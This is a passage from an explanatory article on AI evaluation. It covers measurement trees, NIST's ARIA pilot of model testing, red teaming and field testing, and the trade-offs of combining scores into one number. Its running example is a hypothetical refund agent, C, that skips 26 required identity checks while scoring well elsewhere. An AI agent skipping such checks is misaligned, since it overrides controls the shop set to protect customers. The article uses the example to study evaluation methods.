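| Rules | Minimum of identity check and privacy | 96 | 60 | 70 |

If every node used the mean, A and C would tie at 92.25 again. Using the minimum for the rules instead puts A seven points ahead, because C's perfect privacy score no longer makes up for its skipped checks. A reader who disagrees with the result can find the node that produced it and recalculate the score.

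Greenberg and colleagues also rank one tree above another when both have the same structure and summary functions and every node in the first scores at least as high as the matching node in the second. This is a *partial ordering*, because it leaves some pairs unranked. C's tree ranks above B's, but A's and C's are unranked because C scores higher on service and A on rules. Comparing trees therefore can't rank any pair that dominance on the four original scores left unranked. Only the overall score can rank those pairs, and it depends on the chosen functions.

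The paper also draws part of HELM as a tree, with mean win rates at several nodes. This doesn't quite fit the definition, because a model's mean win rate depends on other models' scores as well as on the data below the node. Adding a model can therefore change a node's mean win rate even if nothing below that node has changed.

### NIST's pilot

NIST tried measurement trees in a pilot called ARIA 0.1. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, users ask about a series but don't want spoilers. In Meal Planner, they ask for recipes that fit their diet, and in Pathfinder, they plan a trip.

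Each scenario had three levels of testing. In *model testing*, the evaluators used a fixed list of prompts, such as eight about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people used the applications as they normally would. The scenarios were harmless substitutes for more serious cases, with plot spoilers standing in for private or dangerous information.

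The trees used labels from annotators and questionnaire responses from red teamers and field testers. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues, judging for example whether the application had broken a rule or given outdated information. On whether it had broken a rule, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The questionnaires asked field testers, for example, to rate how helpful and complete the application's answers were on a seven-point scale. NIST converted the labels and questionnaire responses it used to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable.

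The full report, which NIST (2025) published, gives example scores for three of the applications.

| Node | Summary | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | Highest of the three levels | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Model testing | Annotations only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | Mean of annotations and questionnaires | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | Mean of annotations and questionnaires | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

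The meal planner's overall risk score comes entirely from model testing. Field testers were much more satisfied, and the risk score from their questionnaires was only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, that the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. They add that the high scores came from small samples. Taking the highest score from the three levels of testing makes small samples a bigger problem, because the highest score tends to be one that chance has raised. Averaging the three would give the meal planner 4.16, still the highest score of the three applications.

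The TV guide's overall risk score depends on NIST's use of the median at one node further down the tree. That node combines five field-test questionnaire scores (5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0), which have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. If NIST had used the mean there, the field-testing score would have been 3.46 and the overall risk would have been 3.55 instead of 4.29. The overall score would then have come from red teaming, so a developer reading the tree from the top might have started by fixing a different problem.

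Some of the annotators' questions also did not separate the applications. In field testing, all three scored 7.41 or 7.42 for superfluous information. The applications may have been equally long-winded, but the annotators made only 65 annotations in the category that includes this question.

NIST warns that comparing the three columns is not meaningful, because each shows a different application doing a different task. The published trees give every question on a branch equal importance, and NIST intends to explore weighting them. It has not yet developed methods for carrying uncertainty up the tree. Until such methods exist, Greenberg and colleagues consider the trees better suited to describing a system than to comparing systems. NIST also decided which questions counted as evidence of validity only after the testing, though it may decide this when designing future evaluations.

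NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for oversight or certification. NIST has continued to develop the approach and published a planning manual for similar evaluations in September 2026. It also released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft of a more general method for organisations that want to build their own tests.

### The case for keeping one number

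Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient". But there are good reasons to calculate one. The trees have a single score at the top, and Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score so that they can compare agents.

Making a decision involves weighing the scores, even if nobody writes down the weights. A shop that looks at the four scores and picks C has decided that C's extra refunds, better privacy and more truthful reports outweigh 26 skipped identity checks. If the shop had to state its weights, customers and staff could object to them before the agent started work.

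Fixing the rule before testing also makes the shop accountable. A supplier whose agent loses can recalculate the result. Without a rule, a manager can look at the scores and then emphasise success to favour C or identity checks to favour A, and nobody can show that the manager departed from the plan.

A profile also makes selective reporting easier. Suppose three suppliers sell equally good agents, and each of four independent scores is equally likely to put any of them first. Each supplier then has an 80 per cent chance of leading on at least one score, which it can advertise. With twelve scores, the chance is over 99 per cent. If everyone has agreed on one overall score, only one supplier can claim first place.

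These arguments support fixing the rule in advance, but they don't justify hiding the scores that went into the total. C's supplier can't tell from an average of 92.25 that the agent skips identity checks. A hospital and a shop may need different weights, and neither can apply its own if only the total is published. Once suppliers know the formula, they also have a reason to improve whichever score is easiest to raise. Under equal weights, A's supplier could make up for 10 more skipped identity checks by completing 10 more refunds.

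An overall score is therefore most useful alongside the profile, the minimums and the range of weights for which the decision stays the same. If the shop requires at least 95 on identity checks, A wins regardless of the weights. Without this requirement, and with the other three scores weighted equally, the winner changes when the identity check's weight passes 25 per cent. For anyone unsure whether that weight should be 20 or 30 per cent, the overall scores don't settle the choice between A and C.

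The profile can also suggest an option that no ranking includes. C's only weakness is the identity check, so the shop could change its payment tool to refuse any refund without that check, and then retest C. If C responds by doing the missing checks and otherwise performs as before, it will dominate A. If C instead abandons each refund the tool refuses, it will complete only 69 or 70 refunds out of 100, and A will be the better choice.
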